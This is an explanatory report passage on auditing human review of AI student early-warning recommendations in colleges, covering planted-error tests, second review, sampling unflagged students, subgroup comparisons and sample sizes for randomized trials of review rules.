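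Hiding the first decision matters because people may defer to colleagues even more than to software. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if it came from an AI rather than a person. Overall, final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% compared with 85.0%), so this doesn't support replacing the first adviser.

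The college should begin with the overrides, since there are few of them. If second reviewers checked every override by the two invented teams, they would find that 20 of Team A's 80 were mistaken, compared with 90 of Team B's 120, a difference that is clear without statistical analysis.

Errors that the teams accepted are much harder to find this way. The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate for decision logs. A 10% sample of the recommendations that Team A accepted would contain 192 cases, including about four of the 40 errors it missed. Team B's sample would contain about seven missed errors, but chance could easily make Team A's count higher. Planted errors therefore measure the catch rate better where a rule exists, while second review is better for finding out what kinds of mistakes advisers make.

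The ICO recommends writing down the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance before testing. Otherwise, a college that finds a 6% error rate may decide afterwards that 6% was acceptable. The ICO also wants a way to re-review decisions in case one reviewer proves unreliable.

A second review can miss an error when both advisers share the same mistaken belief about a rule, so their agreement shows that they are consistent but not that they are right.

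### Students whom the software never flagged

To learn about the students its software missed, a college has to check students who were not flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of payments in the main American food-assistance programme. When the AI detected a smaller share of errors than the researchers expected, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions down to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review, which can also find errors in unflagged cases, raised that number to 25. This was a simulation, but the logic also applies to early-warning systems. The more students the software misses, the more a college gains from a second way of finding them.

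Talking to a random sample of students without a flag shows advisers why the software missed some who were going to leave, while there is still time to help them. The sample gives only a rough count of such students. In the earlier example of 1,000 students, 45 of the 725 without a flag later left. If advisers contacted a random 100 of the 725 and found six who were going to leave, the college could conclude only that the software had missed between about 16 and 91 students. The college can get an exact count at the end of the year by checking how many of the students who left never had a flag.

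The same year-end check doesn't work for flagged students. If an adviser calls a flagged student and the student then stays, the record doesn't show whether the flag was wrong or the call worked.

### Results by student group

Suppose 380 of the 1,900 correct recommendations that Team A reviewed were for transfer students, and so were 12 of the 20 that the team mistakenly overrode. The false override rate would be 3.2% for transfer students and 0.5% for everyone else, but the overall rate of 1.1% would look excellent. The likely cause of the difference would be that advisers distrust how the software handles transferred credit, perhaps because it used to handle it poorly.

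A college should make the same comparison by race, sex, disability, family income and whether a student's parents went to university, where it can lawfully use the data. Small numbers are a serious problem, because estimating a 60% catch rate to within ten points takes about 92 planted errors for each group, or 460 for a college with five groups. It may be more practical to give advisers the same invented record with randomly varied background details and see whether they treat it differently.

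Universities should continue comparing groups of students after the adviser's decision. TASO recommends recording what support students use after someone contacts them, and whether some groups use it less. A review could be equally accurate for every group but still refer most students with evening jobs to support they can't easily use, such as a tutoring centre that closes at five.

### Random assignment to review rules

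A college could test whether discussion is worthwhile by running a trial with recommendations of moderate importance. It could randomly assign half the students to a rule that requires a conversation and half to one that requires only a check by the adviser, then compare all the students assigned to each rule, as in the trials of phone calls. TASO suggests that developers build random assignment into early-warning software, along with ways to test different methods of choosing which students to flag. It also wants universities to choose the main outcome before the trial begins.

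Adding a third group that receives the software's advice directly would show what the adviser contributes. The college shouldn't include cases in this group where the law requires a person, where a mistake would be hard to reverse, or where a student may be in distress. Assigning whole advising teams to each rule may also be better, because an adviser who holds conversations with some students may start asking the others the same questions. This takes more students, since those who share a team tend to have similar results.

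The number of students the trial needs depends on the outcome it measures. A college would need about 1,500 recommendations under each rule, assigned individually, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong recommendations from 5% to 3%. A large university could manage that in a term, though someone would have to determine which final recommendations were wrong. A college would need about 4,700 students under each rule to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 85% to 87% in the share of students who return the next year. Most colleges would have to run that trial with others.
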